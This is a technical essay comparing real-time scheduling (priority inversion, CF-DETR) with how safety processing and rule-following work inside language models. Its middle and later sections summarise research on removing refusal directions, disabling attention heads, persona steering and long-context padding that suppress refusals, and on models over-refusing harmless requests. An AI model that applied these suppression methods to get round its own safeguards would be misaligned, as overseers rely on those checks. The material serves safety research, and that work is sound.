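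The engineers repeated the same activities on Earth, with a tool that recorded which tasks ran and which system services they used. They reproduced the failure in less than 18 hours, and the cause was obvious from the recording. VxWorks offered priority inheritance, but its maker, Wind River, had left it off by default for this facility to improve performance. Turning it on would affect every lock of this type that the software created afterwards, so the team analysed and tested the effects before sending the change to Mars. The change corrected the problem.

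Tests before launch had missed the fault because it appeared only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were very busy. The team had tested the data rates it considered the best case, but the real rates on Mars were higher. The engineers had seen the fault once before landing but could not reproduce it, and they put the landing software first. Reeves defends that decision because the team had designed the spacecraft to recover from resets. The engineers had protected other locks in the flight software against inversion but, Reeves writes, "just missed" this one.

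### When a neural network processes everything at once

A neural network can cause a similar delay without any lock. Buttazzo (2024), in *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems*, explains that when several models share hardware, each normally runs without interruption. If a critical task arrives just after a minor one has started, it has to wait until the minor one finishes. Priority inheritance would not shorten this wait, because the minor task is already running as fast as it can. The system has to divide the work into smaller pieces so a more urgent task can start between them.

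Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Algorithmic Priority Inversion in Mission-Critical Perception Pipelines*, apply this idea to self-driving cars. They use "priority inversion" more broadly, for any case in which less important computation happens before, or together with, more important computation. A typical perception system processes whole camera frames in the order they arrive. The network processes the car ahead and a faraway object together, and neither result is ready until it has processed the whole frame. Liu and colleagues note that although networks assign greater attention weights to important inputs, these weights do not affect how much processing each input receives.

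Their system works as follows:

1. A laser sensor measures the distance to each object, and the software cuts a box around each one from the camera image. It discards the background.
2. Each box gets a deadline, the time until the car would collide with the object.
3. If a newer image of the same object arrives while the old one is still waiting, the software drops the old one.
4. A network classifies each object in up to four stages. It gives a rough answer after the first stage and a better one after each further stage. The scheduler can switch to another object between stages.
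5. The graphics processor handles boxes of the same size together if they are at the same stage. The scheduler picks the batch with the greatest total value, which depends on how confident the network expects to be. Critical objects count for more.

Liu and colleagues tested this on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles, with recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. Processing a full frame took 350 ms on average, but the camera recorded a frame every 100 ms. Processing only the boxes, in batches, took 105 ms, and dropping duplicates reduced this to 83 ms. These savings come from doing less work and doing it in parallel, so they are not evidence that the order matters.

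That evidence comes from a separate test of the schedulers, in which the researchers replayed the recordings at different speeds. Their own schedulers missed almost no deadlines at any speed. Across all objects, processing in arrival order did about as well as a scheduler that put the nearest deadline first but could not interrupt a task, because most objects in view had similar deadlines. But for critical objects, those due within a second of coming into view, processing in arrival order missed far more deadlines than the schedulers that took urgency into account. A test on ordinary traffic alone could therefore have missed the problem, much as the tests before Pathfinder's launch did.

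Dropping duplicates can also discard boxes that show different objects. In the original version of the work, *On Removing Algorithmic Priority Inversion from Mission-critical Machine Inference Pipelines* (2020), a loose criterion for duplicates removed 66.7% of the boxes, but about one in 200 of the removed boxes showed a different object. A stricter criterion removed only 34.6% of the boxes and made this error in about one in 2,000 of those removed.

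The scheduler in the 2020 paper orders object recognition only for the software that plans the car's path, and a separate safety system should be able to override that software. The paper suggests that the safety system might use no AI, only distance sensors that trigger an emergency response. The method therefore makes perception more responsive but does not guarantee that the car avoids collisions. It also depends on the laser sensor to rank the objects before the network processes them. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because finding the urgent part of a text usually requires reading it.

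### A transformer that does the critical part first

*CF-DETR* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) ranks objects without a laser sensor. It uses a detection transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets every patch attend to every other. More patches make the transformer more accurate but slower. On an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, one such detector took 129 ms with 795 patches and 226 ms with 11,394, while its accuracy rose from 56.9% to 72.9%. The gain was mostly in small objects, since the detector found large ones, such as nearby vehicles, almost as well with few patches.

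CF-DETR therefore splits the work for each camera into two passes. A coarse pass over the whole image finds the large objects and must finish by the deadline. An optional fine pass then re-examines only the regions where the coarse results were uncertain. Even in the hardest images, the fine pass needs fewer than 6,000 patches, compared with more than 10,000 for the whole image at that resolution.

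Coarse passes always have priority over fine ones, but neither can be interrupted, so a fine pass that starts too late could delay the next coarse one. To prevent this, the scheduler starts a fine pass only if its longest expected run would end before the next coarse pass is due. The priority ceiling protocol similarly makes a task wait even though the resource it needs is free, because a more important task may soon need that resource.

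The deadline test for coarse passes extends the response-time equation from the previous section:

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/Tj⌉ Cj

The new term B is the length of the longest coarse pass of any lower-priority camera, because that pass may have just started and cannot be interrupted. One of the tested combinations has four cameras, each with a new image every 560 ms. The longest measured times for the parts of a coarse pass on the Orin add up to 139.7 ms. The highest-priority camera may have to wait for one other pass, so its R is 279.4 ms. The lowest-priority camera may have to wait for the other three cameras, so its R is 558.8 ms. All four meet their deadlines with at least 1.2 ms to spare. On these figures, 99.8% of the time is reserved for coarse passes. Fine passes can run only because coarse passes usually finish early or run together in batches, which is faster.

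The guarantee depends on the accuracy of those execution times, which Shin and colleagues obtained by measuring each part 1,000 times. A part could still take longer than it did in any of those measurements, and here a delay of 2 ms would be enough to miss a deadline.

In the tests, every version of CF-DETR detected critical objects almost as accurately as the underlying detector could without deadlines, and more accurately than an earlier scheduler called DNN-SAM. The researchers also built a one-tenth-scale model car, programmed it to brake when it detected an object within 1.5 m, and drove it towards an obstacle at about half a metre per second. The car hit the obstacle in all ten trials with the standard detector, but stopped in all ten with CF-DETR, on average 0.88 m away. The standard detector had no fast coarse pass, so the trials show the benefit of the whole design and not of the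 scheduling alone.

CF-DETR also uses size as a proxy for danger. It classifies an object as critical if it covers more than 16,384 pixels, the area of a 128-by-128 square. A small child further down the road might cover fewer, and detecting the child would then depend on the optional pass. The schedule can guarantee time only for what the designers have defined as critical, even if that definition leaves out dangerous objects.

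### What a language model system could inherit

Priority inheritance applies when a critical task has to wait for something that a less important task holds. Sha and colleagues designed it for programs on one processor, so applying it to language models is an analogy. But in some systems built around these models, a critical task does have to wait for something a less important task holds.

Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder, which a safety check has to approve first. The check needs a summary of the conversation, which a small model writes. Summaries are rarely urgent, so the operator runs them at a lower priority than user requests. When the server is busy, user requests keep running ahead of the summary, and the check has to wait for all of them even though it has the highest priority on the server. The summariser is in the same position as the weather task on Pathfinder, except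 that the check is waiting for its output rather than for a lock.

With inheritance, the server would raise the summary to the check's priority as soon as the check needed it, and later summaries would run at background priority. If the summariser was waiting for a retriever, a program that fetches documents, the retriever would inherit the priority too. The same would apply if the check was waiting for another model to generate a text, such as the agent's explanation of its plan. A server can usually switch between requests after each token, so the summary would not have to wait for a long answer to finish. But the check's wait is bounded only if the summary has a maximum length.

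Priority inheritance can deliver the summary sooner, but it does not improve the summary. On Pathfinder this didn't matter, because the weather task only had to release a lock. A summariser can finish on time and still leave out the rule that the check needs, and Chen's experiment with GLM-5.1 showed that such an omission can determine whether an agent breaks the rule. The summariser would therefore need to inherit the check's standard of care as well as its priority. This goes well beyond the 1990 protocol, in which a task does the same work at any priority. In Vestal's terms, if the check is at level A, a summariser that can change its verdict should not be at level D. The summariser might need a more capable model, enough tokens to keep every rule, and tests as strict as those for the check.

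It could also be expensive, because if every action needs approval, the summariser will work to the higher standard almost all the time and the operator will save little by using a cheap model. Yodaiken's advice to reduce competition suggests removing the dependency instead. The rule-based check that Shen and colleagues added to their agent works from stored rules, so it doesn't have to wait for a summary or rely on one. This works for a rule such as "never delete this folder", but a rule such as "delete only what the user has approved" depends on what the user said earlier, so the check needs the full history, a reliable record of approvals or a good summary.

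The analogy with priority inversion fails inside the network because layers hold no locks and run in a fixed order that no medium-priority task can interrupt. When a rule has a small attention share, the later layers run without waiting for more information about it, so there is no delay for priority inheritance to shorten. An engineer could still try to protect the parts of the network that detect harm or produce refusals, but would first have to find them.

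## Whether safety processing can be identified inside a transformer

To reserve computation for safety processing inside a transformer, an engineer would have to know which components do that processing and what else they do. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) set three tests for a part of a network responsible for safety. Changing that part should change how safely the model behaves, it should leave other abilities intact, and researchers should find the same part when they use different sets of harmful requests.

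Nearly all the evidence concerns refusal, because it is easy to measure, and it comes from open models that are small by current standards.

### A single direction and its revisions

A token's list of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers. The point's position along a direction is a single number that can track a property of the text, such as its sentiment or language.

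In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared how 13 open chat models represented harmful and harmless requests. In each model, they found one direction that refusal largely depended on. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Other abilities hardly changed, so the direction seemed to pass the first two tests.

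Later work confirmed that simple changes can control refusal but revised the idea of a single mechanism. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that influence refusal independently of one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) measured a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, answer incomplete questions and do things the model can't do. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Joad and colleagues' explanation is that many kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, while more specialised features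 shape the wording.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds a direction common to safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge. Reserving computation for this direction would therefore protect replies like "I don't know which file you mean" as well as "I won't help with that".

According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different tokens, and that a model may still represent a request as harmful when it fails to refuse.

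*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested how much of a model's moral representation affects its decision to refuse. The experiment used matched pairs of requests that call for opposite moral judgements. It swapped part of the representation between the two requests and measured how far this moved two signals, one for refusing and one for judging the request to be wrong. In OLMo-3, larger swaps moved the judgement signal further, up to 66% of the effect of a full swap. The refusal signal levelled off at about 24%, close to what a single direction for harm could account for. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seemed to depend on a narrow cue for harm and not on most of the model's moral representation.

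This finding rests on 42 pairs, too few to establish statistically that the two signals differ, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests. In Llama-3.1, by contrast, the refusal signal moved by 85% and the judgement signal by 79%, so its refusals were apparently based on much broader moral content.

### No stable location

A direction in a model's activations shows where a result appears, but doesn't identify the components that compute it. Researchers have looked for those components among attention heads, individual parameters, whole layers, and the experts in mixture-of-experts models.

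Safety processing is mostly spread across many attention heads. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the most important head supplied 11.7% of the heads' specific contribution to the refusal signal, and that it took 67 heads to reach 80%. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) tested heads in a Llama model by copying the output of one head at a time from a request that the model answered into one that it refused. The best heads reversed 3 of 49 mistaken refusals of harmless requests, and none of the 15 heads tested reversed any of ten refusals of harmful ones. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis*, the heads that contributed most were concentrated in late layers in Llama and Qwen models but spread across middle and late layers in Gemma. However, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which disabling a single head made harmful responses 16 times as common.

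Li and colleagues examined four published methods for finding a "safety region", a set of parameters, neurons or layers on which safe behaviour is supposed to depend. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests and divided the number of components in all ten regions by the number in at least one. A value of 1 would mean identical regions. Most values were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. The researchers could not reproduce the regions reported for the method that looks for whole layers. When they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary requests, the overlap fell further, for example from 0.62 to 0.16 for a neuron-level method on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

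This measure is strict, because a component drops out if even one of the ten sets misses it, but strictness alone doesn't explain the results. Nine of the sets came from the same source. In one test, adding the last of these nine lowered the overlap by 3.3%, while adding the set from a different source last lowered it by 23.7%. The region found therefore seems to depend on the requests used to find it. Li and colleagues suggest that the relevant components may vary with the input, that a region may exist without a sharp boundary, or that other components may take over when some are held fixed. They also note that a method can improve safety in a particular setting without finding a stable region.

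Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has its own directions in a model's parameters. They identified the directions in which safety training had changed the parameters most, then trained the model further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. The directions mattered for both kinds of training, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful kind. Keeping only the part of the new parameter changes that lay along these directions improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large random part, and it also made the harmful training more effective. When harmful examples were mixed into the mathematics problems, filtering out the same directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill. The researchers also found no separate safety directions in the activations of the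 five models.

These results are compatible with a single direction controlling refusal, since many components can help compute that direction while also doing other work.

### When the decision forms

Safety processing may happen at a predictable time even if it has no fixed place in the network. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the same requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The probabilities that the two versions assigned to the tokens of a harmful answer also differed much more for the first few tokens than for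 later ones.

On this evidence, a reserve would matter most when the response begins, but the limit comes partly from how developers trained these models. The staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did between tokens 20 and 100 of a response. The information needed for a later refusal may also already be present. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open a model's turn into the middle of harmful responses. They could read the model's assessment of harm clearly at those tokens, and more clearly the longer the response had continued, but could barely read it at the ordinary tokens around them.

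In reasoning models, the decision whether to refuse can form anywhere in the reasoning before the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, in the 2026 version of *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four such models with 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They generated five reasoning traces for each request and five answers for each trace. Answers that followed the same trace agreed much more than answers to the same request in general, which should not happen if the models decided before they began to reason. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused.

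To find out where in the trace this happened, the researchers took requests for which the trace made a large difference. They kept the first sentence and let the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's output, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. This could be because OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety policies or because it is larger, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

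Reblitz-Richardson also found that GPT-OSS-20B's decision whether to refuse a request could still change in either direction during reasoning. In small samples, reasoning in favor of refusal made the model refuse all seven harmless requests tested, and reasoning in favor of complying reversed six of ten refusals.

The single-direction account fits these models less well. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a direction that influenced refusal in all four, but its influence was less reliable than in ordinary chat models. Removing it also lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests, typically by 5 to 30%. A likely reason is that an ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse at the boundary between the request and the response, where one measurement can capture the decision. A reasoning model's decision also depends on what it has written since, and the direction measured in these models overlaps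 with what they need for reasoning in general. Computation reserved for safety would then have to cover the whole trace, though in the distilled model any reserved after the first sentence might come too late.

### Refusal that disappears before the answer

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether a response is a refusal. They applied it at every token of the reasoning trace to get a refusal score. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose as the model worked through a harmful request and then stayed about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning.

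The researchers then estimated how much each attention head raised or lowered the score at that point. A small fraction lowered it strongly. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests a model answers instead of refusing) to below 10%. In two of these models, it had been between 19% and 38%, depending on the test.

If starvation had left the model without enough computation to detect harm, the score should have been low throughout, and more computation should have helped. But the score was already high, and refusals increased when the researchers removed computation, either by switching off heads or by cutting the reasoning short.

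Each attention head distributes its own weights, so switching off one head gives the others in its layer no extra attention. The recovery therefore suggests that the heads were adding something that worked against refusal, rather than that the closing tokens were short of attention. A shortage was a possible explanation because those tokens can get information about the earlier reasoning only through attention.

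A larger token budget or a guaranteed share of attention would not remove those heads. The closest analogy in an operating system is memory protection, which stops one program from overwriting another's results. Yin and colleagues preferred retraining to switching the heads off, because the heads may also serve other tasks and the rest of the network can partly compensate for their loss. From about 40,000 safety examples, they chose the 700 in which the score dropped most. Training on these reduced harmful compliance to between 3 and 6%, while training on the full set reduced it to between 1 and 2.5%.

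However, the probe may be detecting harmful topics, at least in part, rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations. If so, the high score shows that the model had recognised the harm, but not that it was ever going to refuse. The experiments with the heads are stronger evidence because they changed the models' answers.

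In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) report a second case of late suppression. They shifted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, and its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. More than half of the responses became incoherent, so not all the lost refusals turned into harmful answers. Cancelling the shift in one late layer brought the refusal rate back to 96.8%, while a random change of the same kind had no effect. The model had evidently still computed what it needed in order to refuse. Because Zhong and Li caused the suppression, their result shows that it is possible, but not how often it happens in normal use.

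Ordinary task demands may have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a model to answer with a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, suppresses refusal. This may be competition between two processes, but one could override the other even if both had enough computation.

### Features that share dimensions

Competition could also arise within the lists of numbers themselves. A feature is a property that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A space with d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as directions that are not all at right angles. This is called superposition, and it causes features to interfere with one another.

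Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. It reads each feature by measuring how far the combined vector extends along that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network can recover the correct values by setting negative readings to zero. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, each adds 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to the other's, so both readings are 0.5. If the first feature represented harm, the network would now read it at half strength, even though the request was no less harmful.

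Superposition works well when few features are active at once, because features then rarely collide. Avoiding collisions altogether would take many dimensions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to the square of the number of features active at once. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes features as competing for the same directions, so that changing one disturbs others. Reserving capacity for a feature would mean giving it a dimension that no other feature uses. In some of the toy networks, the most important features did get their own dimensions, but "important" there meant important to the training objective.

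The evidence that superposition causes safety failures is indirect. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) relates superposition to a network's vulnerability to adversarial inputs, a broader problem than failing to refuse. Yin and colleagues mention superposition as a reason switching off heads might damage other abilities, not as the cause of the drop they found. Reblitz-Richardson's measurements give mixed evidence. All four models studied had only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions of activity at the token where the refusal decision forms, which leaves little room to keep signals separate. But the refusal signal lay in a part of the space with very little other activity, where interference should be weak. Direct evidence would have to show that unrelated features weaken the harm signal on particular requests, that the model then answers those requests, and that separating the features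 restores refusal.

### Behaviour that has no parts of its own

Refusal is a narrow behaviour with recognisable wording, so it should be one of the easiest kinds of safety processing to isolate. Honesty, following an operator's policy and noticing a dangerous side effect are probably harder. For example, an agent that deletes a folder should notice if the folder holds the only backup. This requires knowledge of backups and the file system, which the agent also uses to delete the right folder. Similarly, a policy such as "never quote prices" probably relies on the same mechanisms as "answer in French". If so, there is no separate safety processing to reserve computation for, and reserving it for the shared mechanisms would amount to reserving it for the whole model. The experiments on separability cover harmful requests, so they don't test whether these other behaviours can be isolated.

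Refusal and honesty may overlap in this way. Wollschläger and colleagues report that removing the original refusal direction from Gemma 2 2B also lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 55.8 to 47.8. When they instead removed a direction fitted to have fewer side effects, the score was 51.4. Better measurement therefore reduced the overlap in this model but did not eliminate it.

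A safety behaviour that researchers can isolate may not be the one most worth protecting. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson could remove refusal with almost no change in the accuracy of the model's moral judgements, but refusal seemed to depend on little more than a cue for harm. In Llama-3.1, refusal drew on broader moral understanding, and removing refusal lowered the accuracy of moral judgements from 75% to about 60%. If this pattern holds in other models, the refusals that draw on the most understanding will be the hardest to give a separate computation budget.

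However, a reserve can belong to a piece of text, such as the tokens of a rule, rather than to a component. An engineer can locate those tokens exactly, even without knowing which parts of the network will use them.

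## Competition for attention in long contexts

The tokens of a rule are easy to locate, but they compete for attention with every other token in the context. In each head, every token i has a score sᵢ, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The softmax denominator is a sum over all tokens so far. Each new token adds a positive term, so if the other scores stay the same, every other token loses the same fraction of its weight. An irrelevant token with a low score receives almost no weight, but a hundred thousand of them together can receive most of it.

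Suppose one token of a rule has an attention score 8 points higher than the other tokens, which all score the same. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the token's attention weight among n tokens is about 2,981 / (2,981 + n − 1). Its weight is one half when its score is ln(n − 1) higher than the others, because its term in the softmax then equals the sum of all the other terms.

| Tokens in the context | Weight with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for half the weight |
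|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 11.5 |

A rule usually has more than one token, which raises its share of attention. If the attention logits of a rule's 50 tokens are all 7.6 higher than those of the other tokens, the rule gets half the attention weight in a context of 100,000 tokens.

An attention head could stay focused on a relevant token in a growing context if that token's lead in score over the others could grow too. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that this lead can grow only up to a limit. A transformer has a finite vocabulary, and attention outputs averages of bounded values, so a head's scores stay within a fixed range however long the text is. If that range has width δ, the largest term in the softmax sum is at most e^δ times the smallest. Each of the n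 tokens in the context therefore gets a weight between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so every weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as n grows, an effect the paper calls dispersion.

They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. At those sizes, the head put its attention weight on the right item, but as they kept doubling the set, the weight spread more and more evenly across the items. Obeying one prohibition in a long conversation is similar because it also depends on a few items among many.

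How soon dispersion matters depends on δ, which varies widely between heads. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two of Google's Gemma models, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens, and found an average of 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. With a spread of 5.7, a single token can hold at most 7% of the attention weight among 4,000 tokens and 0.3% among 100,000. But the largest spread in any head was 32.7, enough in principle for one token to outweigh a hundred trillion others. A typical head therefore disperses early, but a few heads might not disperse at any practical length.

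One remedy is to divide all the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, which widens the gaps between them. At a temperature of 0.7, a token's lead of 8 becomes 11.4, and its weight among 100,000 tokens rises from 3% to 48%. However, this helps whichever token scores highest, so if a passage of tool output scores higher than the rule, a lower temperature makes the rule's share even smaller.

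### A prohibition that fades during a conversation

If dilution weakens rules, models should follow them less often as an ordinary conversation gets longer. Gamage tested this in March and April 2026 by having 12 models debug a simulated web application in long conversations, over 4,416 trials. At turn 2, the model read a file with eight rules. Three required a phrase in every response, and five banned something, such as bullet points, code blocks or the word "however". At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

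The experiment had three arms. In the first, the model had only the three tools it needed. In the second, it also received descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. The third arm, run on only two models, replaced the cloud-computing descriptions with slightly longer descriptions of monitoring tools unrelated to cloud operations.

Even without the extra tools, Mistral Large 3 became much less likely to obey the ban on bullet points. It did so in 73% of the reports requested at turn 5, but in only 33% of those at turn 16 and 20% of those at turn 25. Every report included the required incident number, and the other two required phrases appeared in at least 93% of reports. In Qwen 3.5, compliance with the same ban fell from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25. Gamage argues that following a ban depends on attention to a file that is further and further back, whereas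 the model can copy a required phrase from its own recent responses. An operator who checks only for required phrases would therefore not notice that the model was breaking the bans.

This possibility is worrying, but the evidence for it has several gaps. The rules concerned formatting, and Gamage notes that nobody has tested whether compliance with a ban on revealing passwords would fall at the same rate. Compliance also didn't fall equally across the five bans. In Mistral, it fell from 100% to 53% for the ban on code blocks but stayed at 90% or above for the bans on "however" and on the first person. All five bans were in the same file, so a loss of attention to the file can't be the whole explanation. A stronger habit of using bullet points in reports might contribute. Some requirements failed too, and Qwen included a required closing tag in fewer than half of its reports at every length.

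Models can also copy their own mistakes. Each trial kept the model's earlier responses in the context, so once a response contained bullet points, it became an example for the next one. Gamage acknowledges that this could exaggerate the decline. A cleaner test would give the model a long history in which every earlier response followed the rules.

The monitoring-tool arm is evidence against a simple effect of length, since its descriptions would have done at least as much harm as the cloud tools if only the number of tokens mattered. Gamage attributes 62% of the cloud tools' effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all of it in Llama 3.3 70B, to their content. This could still be competition for attention, since text that resembles the task may get higher attention scores and take more weight. Gamage could not measure attention because commercial services don't reveal it, and neither model was among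 those with a measured decline in individual bans.

Gemma 4 31B's results are also hard to explain by dilution. The model broke a rule in only two of 363 trials, although it had the same growing context. Something in its training or design may have prevented violations, but the experiment doesn't show what.

Gamage recommends repeating the bans before compliance drops below half. Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell below half at about turn 11 in Mistral, with or without the cloud tools, and at about turn 7 in Qwen without them. With the tools, Qwen followed that ban in only 10% of reports as early as turn 5. The Mistral estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from turn 5 to turn 17. None of the three arms tested repeating the bans.

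### Refusals that rise or fall

Long contexts can also make a model refuse harmful requests more or less often. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on AgentHarm, in which agents use simulated tools to carry out harmful or harmless tasks. It used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that difficulty would not hide the effect of length. It added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, and in one case 800,000.

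When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its original level according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing most harmful requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first, then more often as it neared the limit of its context window.

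A higher refusal rate here does not necessarily mean a safer model. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% and Grok's fell to zero, so both were losing the ability to do the work. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. Some agents also refused only after starting the task, when they might already have gathered information or used a tool. The model providers' filters may also have affected the results.

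In this experiment, the safety-relevant tokens were those of the harmful request, which also told the agent what to do. When added text reduces their share of attention, it weakens both the reason to refuse and the ability to comply. If the agent first stops recognizing the harm, refusals should fall, which is the loss of safety that a simple dilution account predicts. The agent may instead lose track of the task first and decline because it is confused. Dilution could contribute to either result, but it isn't enough to predict which one a given model will produce.

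The position of the padding also mattered. In GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance on harmful tasks fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. If attention were spread evenly across the context, the task would get the same share in both cases. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that training rarely includes such a large gap between a task and its execution, so models may handle it badly for reasons other than competition for attention.

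### When a smaller share has the same effect

A head's output depends on what the tokens contribute as well as on how much weight they get. Let a be the rule's share, r the average value of its tokens, and w the average value of all other tokens, each under the head's weights. The output is

a·r + (1 − a)·w

Suppose later layers detect the rule by measuring this output along one direction, where r = 1. If the other tokens contribute nothing (w = 0), a fall in the share from 10% to 1% cuts the signal from 0.10 to 0.01. But if the other tokens carry half as much of this information (w = 0.5), the signal falls only from 0.55 to 0.505. Later tokens can carry it because earlier layers copy it there from the rule. A model's own compliant responses can also carry information about the rule, which may be why required phrases lasted so well in Gamage's test.

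Even a large fall in the signal may not matter. For example, if later layers need a signal of only 0.005, 0.01 is enough. A head with a much wider spread of scores may also still carry the rule when most heads no longer do.

A rule can also fail without losing any of its share. If new text pushes the other way, with w = −0.2, a rule that still has a 10% share produces a total of 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08, so the surrounding text cancels its effect. A smaller share is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to fail. To find out whether share matters in practice, researchers have to change it while keeping the text the same.

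### A guaranteed minimum share

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, made such a change with a method called SpotLight. The user marks a passage, such as a list of instructions, and chooses a target share for it. Each time a head computes its weights, SpotLight checks the passage's current share. If this is below the target, SpotLight adds a bias to the score of every token in the passage:

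bias = ln(target / current share)

Adding ln(x) to a score multiplies its term in the softmax sum by x. If the passage has a 2% share and the target is 10%, SpotLight multiplies its terms by 5. They grow from 0.02 to 0.10 of the old total, but the other terms still make up 0.98, so the new share is

0.10 / (0.98 + 0.10) = 9.3%

The share ends up below the target because the boost also enlarges the sum. The shortfall is greatest when the original share is close to zero, but Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the final share is never less than target / (1 + target), which is 9.1% for a target of 10%. This floor doesn't depend on the length of the context, so it would hold even where ordinary attention had almost completely dispersed.

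Of all the methods for attention, SpotLight comes closest to a reserved budget, although Venkateswaran and Contractor do not draw this analogy. The instructions can receive more than their minimum if a head already gives them more weight, just as a task can receive more than its reserved processor time. But Linux can let other tasks use reserved time that a task isn't using, whereas SpotLight enforces its minimum in every head and layer for every token. Even a head that matches a verb to its subject must give about 9% of its weight to the instructions.

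The floor also applies to the marked passage as a whole. SpotLight leaves the relative weights inside the passage unchanged, so a safety rule that receives a hundredth of the attention on a list of instructions still receives a hundredth of it afterwards. To reserve attention for that rule, an operator would have to mark it alone.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and a target of 10%. On IFEval, a test with checkable instructions such as a minimum length, the models followed every instruction in 51% of prompts on average, up from 43%. In conversations of five turns, accuracy fell by 9.3% on average between the first turn and the last, compared with 18.2% without SpotLight. Simply repeating the instructions at every turn also reduced the decline, from 20% to about 5%, which supports the remedy Gamage recommends.

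The refusal test used 2,000 harmful requests and a system prompt that listed forbidden topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer". SpotLight increased refusals of any kind by 6.2% on average and refusals in the required words by 9.7%. The models also answered slightly more of the harmless requests written to look harmful, although Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B answered slightly fewer.

Since the text stayed the same, these results show that a larger share of attention can change behaviour. The inputs were fairly short, and Venkateswaran and Contractor leave very long contexts to future work, so the results don't establish that a small share causes failures in long conversations. The floor also remains untested at those lengths, where it would be most useful.

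### What the minimum costs

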